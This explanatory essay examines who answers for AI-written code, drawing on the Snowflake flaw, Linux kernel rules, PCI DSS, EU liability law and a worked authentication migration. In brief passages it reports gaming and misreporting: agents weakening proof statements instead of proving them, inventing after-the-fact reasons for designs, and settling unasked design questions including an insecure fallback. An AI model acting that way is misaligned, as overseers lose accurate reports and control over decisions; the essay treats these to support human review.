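Experiments have had mixed results on whether asking an AI assistant for explanations helps people understand the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the five people who got both code and explanations from the assistant scored far higher than those who only had it write code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code had the lowest average of any prompting style, 64%, though their background knowledge was as good as the other students'. Both groups are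 too small to be conclusive. The results may differ because a follow-up question about something puzzling makes a person think, while a request such as "First, explain the whole project" produces a text to skim.

Developers' understanding also depends on what the agent explains. A reviewer can compare an explanation of how the token check works with the code. But if the agent chose tokens without being asked to, its explanation of why may be a plausible story it made up afterwards, and the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. A developer who repeats that story in a review has passed the review without having made the decision.

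Nobody has tested how long readers remember an AI-written explanation, but a team can check how well its engineers understand its own system. One practitioner suggests a quarterly audit in which the team lists the files that change most often, marks those that AI mostly wrote, and asks two engineers to explain each one. Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. If neither engineer can explain a feature, such as how billing recognises a customer, Storey suggests having an agent rebuild it with a different design or different tests, so that the team has to work out what the feature needs to do.

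## Who answers for a design that no engineer fully understands

A team can run a system for years without understanding all of it. But when a customer loses data or an attacker gets in, somebody has to find the fault, explain it and perhaps pay for it. When AI tools are involved, even a fully public code history may not show who wrote the faulty code.

### A flaw credited to the wrong author

In June 2026 Wiz (2026), a Google-owned security company, found a flaw in a public code repository belonging to Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data. Whenever anyone reported a problem there, a script copied the report's title into Snowflake's internal task tracker. The script originally treated the title as data, but an update put it directly into the text of a command. An attacker could then write a title containing a quotation mark followed by their own commands, and the server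 would run them. The update tried to neutralise quotation marks, but only after the title was already part of the command.

The script also had a condition that appeared to limit who could trigger it. The condition read a field that is always empty for this kind of event, so it let everybody through.

Snowflake merged the update on 18 June. Five days later, Wiz's AI agent found the flaw and used it to steal a credential that could read Snowflake's internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake repaired the script the same day and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

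Wiz blamed GitHub Copilot when it published the story in August. The merged change listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI", a tool that suggests repairs for security warnings, as a co-author. SC Media (2026) reported that the commit Copilot co-authored had removed the safe version, and repeated Wiz's explanation that AI assistants often don't know why a team chose a particular pattern. ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* reports that The Hacker News then went through the separate commits and traced the faulty lines to a Snowflake engineer.

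Wiz corrected its account. Copilot's documented contribution was a separate fix in another file. Snowflake had squashed the pull request, which combines all its commits into one, so Copilot looked like a co-author of the whole pull request.

The correction doesn't establish that a person wrote the faulty lines without help. Wiz now says it is unclear whether AI helped write them, and some AI tools leave no signature. The same limitation applies to Georgia Tech's count of AI-written vulnerabilities.

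GitHub's automated security scan had also examined the final version, including the vulnerable file, and reported no problem. Wiz sells security products, so it had a reason to stress this, but the missed flaw matters whoever wrote the code. Knowing the author wouldn't have changed the repair or shown whose job it was to catch the mistake. Rules that assign responsibility by role avoid this problem.

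### The person who submits the change

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system on most servers, holds the submitter responsible. Developers send in changes, called patches, and the maintainer of each part of the kernel decides whether to accept them. Each patch needs a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and names a person, who thereby certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. The line was therefore about where code came from, unlike a company's sign-off, which approves a change for production.

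The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that looks for bugs must never send anything itself, and it must try to reproduce any bugs that aren't trivial, test its fix and disclose what it couldn't test.

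The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* sets this standard for submitters: "You are expected to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit." Maintainers may demand extra tests, ask the submitter to explain the code, or put the patch at the back of the queue. They may also reject a patch without a detailed review if the submitter doesn't understand it. Practitioners elsewhere have proposed that nobody should merge a change they can't explain, and the kernel, a large project, already enforces something close to that.

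The Linux kernel had less success with labels. An earlier version of its documentation told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. In July 2026, Layton (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that the line be dropped because not everyone complied, it gave AI companies free advertising, and its purpose was unclear. Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that it be shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM". In that discussion, the documentation's maintainer said at least one colleague was deleting the lines before applying patches.

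By October, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux kernel's current development cycle, about 10%, carried the label disclosing AI use, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors used language models. The first figure counts changes and the second counts people, but the gap is wide enough that a missing label is almost no evidence that a change was made without AI. The maintainers agreed to drop the label, and the kernel's current rules no longer mention it. A company that wants extra approval for AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly did, would have the same difficulty identifying them.

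Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart objected that a rule makes a project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. Their positions are closer than the argument suggested. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* points out that submitters remain fully responsible and that the guidelines on generated content, which ask for disclosure, stay in place.

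Under the kernel's approach, submitters promise that they understand their patches, but maintainers have to find out whether they do. In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, who had worked on the kernel's memory management for years, stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains, according to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026). He said there were too many AI-made patches for him to review properly, and divided the work among four colleagues.

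### A reviewer who isn't the author

Companies that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which splits responsibility among several people. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the relevant requirement from version 4.0.1. When a company reviews its own software by hand before release, the reviewer must be someone "other than the originating code author" who knows secure coding and review techniques. Management must then approve the release. Management here means anyone the company has formally made accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

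The requirement doesn't define who the author is when an agent writes the code. If a developer at the online shop prompts an agent to add login to the billing service, which handles card data, whether the review is independent depends on who counts as the author.

| Reviewer | If the developer is the author | If the agent is the author |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer | Not independent | Independent on paper |
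| Another engineer | Independent | Independent |
| A second agent | Not a manual review | Not a manual review |

The first column is the better reading. An independent reviewer is useful because they don't share the author's assumptions, but the developer who wrote the prompt shares many of them, as Varda did when he checked Claude's code. The security firm atsec takes a similar view in the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, though this is only one firm's policy. It does not allow AI tools to be authors and holds the human author responsible for everything produced with them.

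The requirement in the last row leaves a bigger gap. It begins "If manual code reviews are performed", and its notes allow a company to use automated tools instead. A company could apparently have a second agent review the first agent's code and call that an automated review, and the rule about independent people would not apply.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, has partly closed this gap with guidance. Its *AI Principles* says that AI systems can't take on responsibility and so shouldn't give management-level approval, though they may provide input to a decision that a person makes. It also says that a company shouldn't fully automate the path from writing code to deploying it, and should log what AI systems do so that it can hold one person responsible. Where possible, the logs should include the prompts and the system's reasoning. Under this guidance,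 the second agent's review is advice to whoever approves the release. The principles aren't binding, but AI systems must still meet any PCI requirements that already apply.

An agent's advice can also take up the accountable person's time. Tabba (2026) writes in *Citation Needed* that Sashiko, an AI reviewer that runs on many of the kernel's mailing lists, finds real bugs, but on difficult parts of the kernel it sometimes reports a bug based on an architectural detail that doesn't exist. The report looks plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it, which requires a better understanding of the architecture than the report shows.

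### The company that supplies the software

If defective software harms a customer, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes the manufacturer liable even if nobody was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May.

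The directive lists software as a product. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or has one designed, so a company can't avoid the role by having an agent do the designing. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A coding agent's supplier may share the liability if courts decide that the code the agent wrote counts as a component. The directive holds a component's maker liable when the component goes into the product, and the agent itself doesn't.

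Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. If an attacker only reads somebody's files, other laws apply, such as data protection law.

Suppose a photo-storage app's backfill contains the same mistake that 1Password's agent made, so pictures uploaded on one day never get an identifier. A later clean-up job deletes every record without an identifier, including a customer's family album, and the customer sues.

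1. The customer has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as proof of the upload and other users' complaints.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as deployment logs and the agent's session records. The order must be proportionate and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
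3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction caused the loss during ordinary use.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the loss if the damage is typical of such a defect. Deleted photos would be typical of this one.
5. The company may rebut these presumptions.

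A company that doesn't understand its own design has difficulty at the last step. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a team that never recorded its reasons isn't withholding anything. Keeping few records can still hurt the company, because without records of which step ran first, it can hardly show that the album disappeared for some other reason.

Complexity can also work against the company. Even after full disclosure, a customer may face excessive difficulty in proving the defect, or that it caused the harm, because the system is so technically complex. If the customer shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it, subject to rebuttal. If the company can't follow its own code, that is good evidence of the customer's difficulty.

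The available defences don't help the manufacturer much. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates. That defence would therefore not cover a defect introduced by an agent's redesign two years after launch. Another defence applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The team's own ignorance doesn't meet that test, because a competent engineer could have worked out the order of a backfill.

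A contract can't exclude this liability towards the injured person. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who signs off a kernel patch for no commercial purpose isn't liable under the directive, but a manufacturer that builds the same code into a device it sells can be.

A company can pay compensation without anyone there understanding the design. It might insure itself and treat the payments as a running cost. Still, the directive gives companies a financial reason to keep track of their designs, because not understanding them is expensive in court.

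### A duty to write the design down

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires some of those records in advance. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, and the manufacturer's remote services that those products need to work. The shop's website alone would probably fall outside the act, but if the shop supplies a mobile app, the act could also cover the billing service.

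Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its main obligations, including technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027.

| After the manufacturer learns of the problem | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
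|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Early warning | Early warning |
| Within 72 hours | Its general nature and any measures taken | An initial assessment and any measures taken |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the 72-hour notification, with the likely root cause |

The first warning needs little detail, but by the third day the manufacturer has to describe the problem in general terms. The final report on an incident has to cover the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it. These deadlines already apply to products that were on sale before September. A team that has never looked at its agent-written login code would have to learn how it works during an attack.

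The technical documentation must describe the architecture, explain how the software components fit together, and assess the cybersecurity risks. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years. This documentation would have helped with DryRun's racing game, because a complete description of the game's parts should show a live connection and lead a reader to ask how the server identifies players on it.

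But the documentation does not have to cover the alternatives the team rejected, as a decision record would. An agent could also generate all of it from the finished code, including invented reasons for the design, and nobody at the company would need to have read it.

From December 2027, the act requires products to protect against unauthorised access, for example through authentication. If a company sells a game with an unguarded connection and a player suffers damage of the kind that rule is meant to prevent, the directive lets the player use the violation to have a court presume the game defective.

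### When the nearest person takes the blame

Under any of these rules, a manager may end up looking for the person who gave the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

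One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame went to the operators. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. In both cases the people at the controls made mistakes, but designers had decided what those people could see and how much practice they got.

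A senior engineer who must approve 15,000 lines a week is in a similar position. The engineer didn't choose the agent, its permissions or the release schedule, and mostly sees tidy code and passing tests. If the unguarded connection gets through, the approval record will show that the engineer accepted it. The company can then say it has dealt with human error and carry on as before. PCI guidance that responsibility must rest with one individual makes this easier if the company gives that person only the responsibility.

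A system still needs a named owner. If a developer relies on the reviewer, the reviewer on the scan, and the company on both, each can reasonably believe that someone else has checked the login. The company can pay compensation, but a specific person has to decide whether a backfill may start and be able to stop it. The agent can't take that role because it can't bear the consequences of a wrong decision.

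Elish's argument doesn't refute this. Elish objects to blame without control, and a company can answer that by giving the owner more control. It can also separate paying for the damage from owning the decision. The Product Liability Directive helps because the customer's claim is against the manufacturer, and the directive's list of liable parties doesn't include the employee who approved the change. The directive doesn't stop the company from firing that employee.

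### What an owner needs

An owner first needs the authority to refuse. Kernel maintainers have it, because they can reject a patch that the submitter can't explain, and no sales department can overrule them on what goes into their part. The developer in Lyu and colleagues' interviews who knew about a hidden danger in the AI-generated code but felt forced to carry on did not have it. Calling that developer the code's owner would be unfair, even though they understood the risk better than anyone. The owner also needs authority over the agent's permissions and the release date. An owner who can only approve or reject finished work under a deadline will rarely reject it, because doing so may mean missing the deadline.

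A company can measure whether its reviewers have enough time. PCI DSS advises companies to monitor reviewers' workloads and give them small amounts of code, because reviewing is tiring. If agents change more login code in a week than its owner can read carefully, the company can slow the agents down, add reviewers or rely on tests for the rest. That decision belongs to the company, which shouldn't record it as the owner's approval.

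Stoakes announced which reviews he no longer had time to do well, and handed them over before his name on a patch became meaningless. The kernel lost an experienced reviewer in those areas, but everyone there now knows that somebody else has to check them. Employees can seldom do the same, and a company engineer who did might get a poor performance rating.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to define, because nobody understands every line of a large system. The kernel's standard, that you understand and can defend what you submit, is reasonable for a patch, but it isn't enough for a design spread over hundreds of changes, even if each submitter can defend their own. Whoever owns the billing login should know its entry points, how the team confirms that each one checks identity, and what happens when somebody steals a token. They can rely on colleagues and tests for much of the rest.

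The owner also doesn't need all this knowledge at the start. LinuxStans reports that Torvalds recently used a language model to make sense of a reported bug in kernel code that was too obscure for him to follow. A separate test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. The model's explanation helped him understand the code, and the tests gave him evidence that didn't depend on the explanation being right. But Torvalds has decades of experience with the kernel and could probably tell when an answer made no sense. A junior developer with the same tool would need a colleague who could judge the answers.

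Before the billing change goes live, the shop can ask an engineer whether they would accept ownership of it on these terms. An engineer who says no will probably have a specific reason, such as having had no say in the choice of tokens or no time to test how to revoke them. The shop can then fix that problem and keep the old sessions running in the meantime.

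## An authentication change taken through review, step by step

An engineer who agrees to own a login change has to know which parts of the work to keep and which to leave to the agent. In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues ran a discussion of this question at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design patterns. The 22 participants spent 90 minutes discussing themes from three earlier interviews. Of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 worked in academia and six in industry. Their median experience was 14 years in software development but five in architecture, and only two rated themselves experts with AI tools.

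Van Heesch and colleagues describe the result as an experience report, not a formal study. It offers informed opinion without experimental evidence. The participants all came from one conference community that cares about architecture more than most developers do, and one vocal participant introduced much of the discussion about harnesses.

The group strongly agreed that people should keep deciding the architecture, answering for the result, and writing the rules that agents work under. One participant's team has a rules document that only people may edit. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI let Codex write its linters, but people had chosen the layers that those linters enforce, so the two practices are more similar than they seem. The group was less sure about accountability in very large systems. One participant thought nobody would accept a single person answering for such a system, and that either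 the AI's supplier would have to pay for damage or the company would have to employ enough people to oversee it.

The group decided how much oversight a change needs by its criticality, which combines uncertainty with how hard the change is to reverse. A new way of formatting dates scores low on both. Deleting ten-year-old accounts involves little uncertainty, but nobody can undo it. One participant said they can accept something they don't fully understand if they can estimate its blast radius.

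Nobody in the group knew how to test a harness. Teams judge it by the code that comes out, but that code may be good only because the task was easy or the model was strong.

### The agent's proposal

In this fictional case, an online shop has a website, an interface for its mobile app, and a WebSocket gateway that support staff use to watch orders change. All three look up users in one session store. In the spring, the session store failed for an hour and nobody could buy anything. A developer asks an agent to prevent a repeat. The agent opens a pull request that replaces the sessions with signed tokens in all three, and the tests pass.

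The change scores high on both parts of criticality because the shop has never run tokens at this scale and can't easily take them back once they are on customers' phones.

The system may not need tokens at all. MDN's *Session management*, from a widely used reference for web developers, recommends server-side sessions wherever the architecture allows, because tokens are more complicated and have their own weaknesses. A second copy of the session store might have prevented the outage with less risk. The agent didn't mention that option, and a developer who looks only at the pull request won't think of it. A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' study called this being blind to part of the solution space. Suppose the engineers compare both options and still choose tokens, because the gateway will soon run on several continents, far from any one store.

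The pull request also settles four questions that the developer never asked.

The agent set tokens to expire after 24 hours. Since a token works until it expires, a dismissed employee would keep access for up to a day. A 15-minute token would reduce that to 15 minutes at most, but some organisations can't accept even that delay. A US security rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The application must terminate existing user sessions upon account deletion* (2025), requires applications to enforce account deletions immediately.

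The usual compromise is a short-lived access token that the app renews with a refresh token at a central login service. The service can refuse the renewal if an administrator has disabled the account, but it needs a central record to check this. If that record is unavailable for an hour, the tokens all expire within 15 minutes and the shop has the spring outage again. Longer-lived tokens would give the developer more of the outage protection they asked for, but they would also let a disabled account keep its access for longer.

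The engineers compromised by setting different token lifetimes for customers and staff. Customers get two-hour tokens that the app renews every hour, so each token has at least an hour left when an outage starts. Staff, who can see other people's orders, get 15-minute tokens.

That limit still fails on the gateway. According to the guide *WebSocket Authentication*, connections can stay open for hours or days after the token that opened them has expired. An employee who connects at 9:00 and loses their job at 9:05 could still watch orders all afternoon, unless the gateway requires a new token over the open connection.

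The agent put one shared secret in all three services' settings. Anyone who can check a token with a shared secret can also make one, so a break-in at the gateway would let the attacker log in as anybody. With a key pair, only the login service holds the private key that signs tokens, and the other services hold a public key that can only check them. The browser also has to store its token, and NIST, the US standards agency, advises against keeping session secrets in the browser's local storage because a malicious script on the page can read it.

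A single authentication check at the main entry point is easy to inspect, but it misses requests that arrive by another route, such as the unprotected WebSocket in the racing games. Putting a check in each service closes that gap, but the team then has to keep three copies consistent.

**Failure.** If a service can't load the key, it can either refuse everybody or admit everybody. The agent also wrote a fallback that admits a request with a bad token if it carries a valid old session. This saves customers a second login, but if an administrator blocks someone's tokens and forgets the session, that person can still get in.

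### Writing it down

A decision record shows these choices to people who weren't there. SlaunchX Handbook's *ADR 0003 session scoped jwt signing*, a real record about the same problem, explains that revoking a session meant keeping a list of banned tokens or waiting for the session's tokens to expire. The company decided to sign each session's tokens with a separate random secret, stored with the session, so that deleting the session cancels its tokens at once. But a service has to fetch that secret from the store for each check, so the shop's engineers can quickly see that SlaunchX's solution would bring back the dependency they want to remove.

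The shop's own record could be this short:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | The session store failed for an hour and stopped all sales. The gateway will soon run on several continents. |
| Decision | Tokens signed with a key pair. Two hours for customers, 15 minutes for staff. The gateway asks for a fresh token every 15 minutes. |
| Alternatives | A second session store (too far from the new gateways). One secret per session (every check needs the store). |
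| Accepted drawbacks | A dismissed employee keeps access for up to 15 minutes. A stolen customer token works for up to two hours. |
| Reconsider if | A contract requires immediate removal, or customer accounts start to hold more sensitive data. |
| Owner | One named engineer |

An agent can draft most of this. Participants in Van Heesch and colleagues' study listed such drafting among the most common and least controversial uses of AI, and some said the records also give agents a memory from one session to the next. But whoever is responsible for support staff has to agree to the 15 minutes in the row on accepted drawbacks, and clicking "approve" on the agent's tenth request that day doesn't count as agreement.

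The team then writes the invariants:

- Every request and every new connection passes an identity check before any data goes out.
- Fifteen minutes after an administrator disables a staff account, it can't get anything from the shop, even over a connection that was already open.
- Logging out, or disabling an account, ends both the old session and the tokens.
- A service that can't complete the check refuses the request.
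- No customer has to log in again because of the change.

The second and third contradict the agent's code, which passed its own tests.

### The order of the move

1Password's agent got the order of a migration wrong even with explicit instructions, so the shop's engineers set the order before any code goes live. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes the standard method. Amazon first updates every server to read the new format while all of them still write the old one, and only then lets any server write the new one. If the shop's login service issued new tokens before the gateway was updated to read them, the gateway might not recognise a customer who had just logged in on the website.

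| Stage | Login service issues | What decides access | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every service can read tokens | Sessions | Session | Reinstall the old version |
| 2. Services compare the two checks | Both | Session | Stop issuing tokens |
| 3. Tokens take over, a few users at a time | Both | Token | Switch back to the session |
| 4. No new sessions | Tokens | Token | Issue both again; recent users have no session to fall back on |
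| 5. Delete the session code and store | Tokens | Token | Rebuild it |

The AWS article advises confirming that every server has finished stage 1, then waiting, usually for a few days. Once servers write the new format, a team can go back one step but not to the original version, which can't read that format. For the shop, stage 4 may be months away, since old copies of the mobile app support only sessions and customers choose when to update.

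Stage 1 has a risk that the table doesn't show. If the new code already admits anyone with an acceptable token, an attacker can get in with a forged one before the shop has issued any tokens. So in the first two stages the services should read tokens and record the result, but not grant any access based on them.

### Trying to break in

Before the system uses tokens to control access, a tester should try to get in without a valid one. According to MDN, the token format allows unsigned tokens and some checking libraries used to accept them, so an attacker could write "I am the administrator" in a token and leave off the signature. The tester tries that first, then an expired token, one signed with the wrong key, a customer's token on a staff page, a WebSocket connection with no token, and an old session after logout. For a longer list, the shop can use the Application Security Verification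 Standard from OWASP, a non-profit security group. Version 5.0.0 has separate chapters on session management and self-contained tokens, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*.

An agent is well suited to attacking the change, as the Snowflake break-in by Wiz's AI agent showed, and it can try thousands of variations overnight. The attack should run in a different session from the one that wrote the code, because that session would repeat its own assumptions. The agent also needs a definition of a successful attack. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that one user reading another's record doesn't crash the program, as a memory bug does. Without the shop's invariants, an agent could open another customer's order and take that for intended behavior.

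The same tests give the shop a partial answer to the focus group's problem with harnesses. An engineer can break a copy of the code on purpose, for example by disconnecting the identity check from the gateway, and see whether any test fails. If every test still passes, the harness has missed the fault, however good the agent's code looks. Wynter tested a checker with planted defects in much the same way. The method only shows whether the harness catches faults that somebody thought to plant.

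### Comparing old and new on live requests

In stage 2 each request carries both a session and a token. The session check decides whether to accept the request, the token check runs alongside it, and the service records every disagreement between them. This shadow comparison treats the old system's results as correct, as SkyWalking's tests did, but uses live requests instead of prepared samples.

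Suppose the shop collects 10 million requests and the two checks disagree on 0.001% of them, or 100 cases. At five minutes each, one person can read them all in a little over eight hours, and an agent can group them by cause first. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. Cases where the new check admits somebody the old one refuses come first, because nobody complains about those, whereas a customer who is newly refused does.

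Some disagreements between the two checks are intended. When an administrator disables a staff account, the session check refuses it at once, but the token check may admit it for another 15 minutes. An agent can confirm that the delay never exceeds 15 minutes, but only the decision record shows that the shop accepted it.

A comparison that finds no disagreements can still miss rare errors. If the new check is wrong on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a million requests produce no disagreement, the error rate is below about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. At 10 million requests a day, up to about 30 wrong decisions a day would still be consistent with that result.

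The bound also assumes that the requests are independent, and they aren't. If 2,000 customers with the same app version sent all one million requests, those may count as closer to 2,000 independent requests, which would raise the bound to about 1.5 per thousand.

Both calculations estimate how often the two checks disagree on traffic like last week's, so neither covers attacks. Ordinary customers don't send unsigned tokens, so the checks could agree on a billion requests even if the new one accepts every forged token. A rate of one in a billion is reassuring for a normal fault, but an attacker who knows about the fault can choose a request that triggers it every time.

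### How Amazon replaced its authorization engine

Amazon made a similar replacement on a far larger scale. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the engine that decides whether to allow each request to AWS, about a billion a second across more than 200 services. After roughly a decade, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change wouldn't alter somebody's access, so they spent four years building a replacement with machine-checked proofs.

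1. They wrote a specification, a simple and slow program that gives the answer the engine should give. They proved 52 statements about it, for instance that an explicit denial always overrides a permission.
2. They wrote a fast version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it returns the same answer as the specification for every possible input.
3. They built a tool that translates the Dafny code into readable Java, so that engineers who knew the old engine could review the new one.
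4. They ran the new engine in the shadow of the old one throughout 2023, at first on 0.1% of samples and eventually on all of them.

The specification and proofs came to about 11,600 lines, four times as many as the implementation. The shadow comparison exposed seven mismatches, all from the specification. The proofs were valid, but they showed only that the new engine matched the specification, which was slightly wrong. In one case, the engineers had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine compared times to the millisecond, so the two engines could give different answers.

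The two methods therefore complement each other. A proof holds for every input, including those an attacker invents, but it depends on the specification being right. A shadow comparison checks the specification against the real system, though only on the traffic that arrives.

The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, and Amazon switched over in early 2024 without incident. The new engine was about three times as fast. That many samples only bound the error rate at 3 in 10¹⁵, which would still allow about one wrong answer every four days at a billion requests a second. Amazon kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month, found no differences and turned it off.

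The precedent is limited for the shop in two ways. Amazon wanted identical behaviour, whereas the shop is deliberately changing how quickly it can remove somebody's access, so it can't check that change against its old system. Amazon's proofs also cover only the decision the engine makes when a service calls it, so they would not cover a service that failed to call it.

### Proofs that agents write

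People took four years to build Amazon's engine, and a shop couldn't spend that long on its login. Agents are now making such proofs much less work. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, says in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that current models make powerful but difficult proof tools vastly easier to use.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite functions to run faster and prove that each new version always gives the same result as the old one. The proofs were in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step. The agent succeeded with 156 of 189 standalone functions. In one case, it replaced a search that took twice as long with each added item with a table that ran over 4,000 times as fast. In 17 larger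 applications, it produced 92 proved rewrites. Nobody had to write a specification, since the old function served as one.

The method can't cover a whole login system. It leaves out file and network access and programs that do several things at once, so it could cover the function that checks a token's expiry date but not a logout that happens during a token renewal. Ye and colleagues also had to translate the applications into Lean first, and they checked the translations with tests, not proofs. Across the 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 88% of the tests that the originals passed. After optimisation, the 17 applications still ran at about 15% of the originals' speed.

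*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that an agent with access to the proof files can weaken the statement instead of proving it. The paper's system freezes the statement before the agent starts, and a software team would have to do the same.

Vatsa and colleagues' work is closer to the shop's needs because it deals with permissions. Their system, AutoCedar, turns written requirements into rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. It first builds limits that define which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves the small pieces behind these limits one at a time. Then a model writes the policy, and a checking program tests it against the limits for every possible request and returns a counterexample if it fails. AutoCedar's policy exactly matched the known correct policy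 in 178 of 200 cases. Without the reviewed limits, the same model's policy matched in 132.

In one of their examples, a musician shares an album and writes that band members may download any track. If the system records "band member" as a label on a user, members of any band can download the album, and later checks can't detect the mistake because they all use the same label. The shop's rule that "support staff may open a customer's order" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean any customer or only the one on the phone. The proof will hold for whichever reading is approved, so the reviewer has to make sure it is the intended one.

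For this change, the shop could reasonably ask an agent for a proved permission policy and a proved token-checking function, but it would still need the shadow comparison and the break-in tests for everything around them.

### Release, rollback and the owner

Stage 3 moves users across gradually. Brooker (2022) points out that this limits how many users a fault affects only if somebody is watching and there is enough time between steps. Suppose a fault locks out one login in 10,000, and the shop has 200,000 logins a day. With 1% of users moved, 2,000 logins a day go through the new check. By the same rule of three, the shop needs 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once, which takes 15 days. A team that doubles the share every morning would reach everyone within a week.

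The shop rolls out the new check by user rather than by request, so that nobody switches between the old and new checks from one click to the next. It moves support staff last because their accounts can open other people's orders.

The rollback needs its own rehearsal. Willison (2022) quotes a paper by the team behind DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, which found that a system may not be the same after a rollback as it was before the release. The team therefore rolls new software back on purpose before every deployment and tests the result. According to AWS's article, the rehearsal also has to resemble production. One Amazon test environment had a single server per service, so old and new versions never ran side by side and the test couldn't show that they were incompatible. In rehearsal, the shop would find that going back from stage 4 to the session check logs out everyone who joined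 since. It should also practise replacing a stolen signing key, because switching back to sessions doesn't help while services still accept tokens signed with that key.

The engineer named in the record starts each stage and can stop it. Most of the surrounding work can go to agents:

| Step | An agent can | A person has to |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Find every place that reads a session, and draft alternatives | Decide whether the shop needs tokens |
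| Decision record | Draft it and flag code that no longer matches | Accept the 15 minutes and the two hours |
| Invariants | Turn each one into tests | Say who may see what |
| Order | Write the stages and confirm each server's version | Approve the order, and decide when old apps stop working |
| Break-in tests | Try thousands of forged or stolen logins | Choose what to protect, and plant a few faults |
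| Shadow comparison | Sort disagreements by cause | Judge which ones the shop intended |
| Release and rollback | Raise the share, and switch back at a set error rate | Set that rate, and authorise stage 5 |

Most entries in the last column need knowledge of the business more than of the code, and a few hours with the right people would settle them. The exception is the first invariant, because its tests cover only the entrances on the list. An agent can draw up that list, but all three agents in DryRun's test overlooked the live connection. So somebody who knows the system should slowly read the code that receives outside requests and look for any entrances missing from the list.
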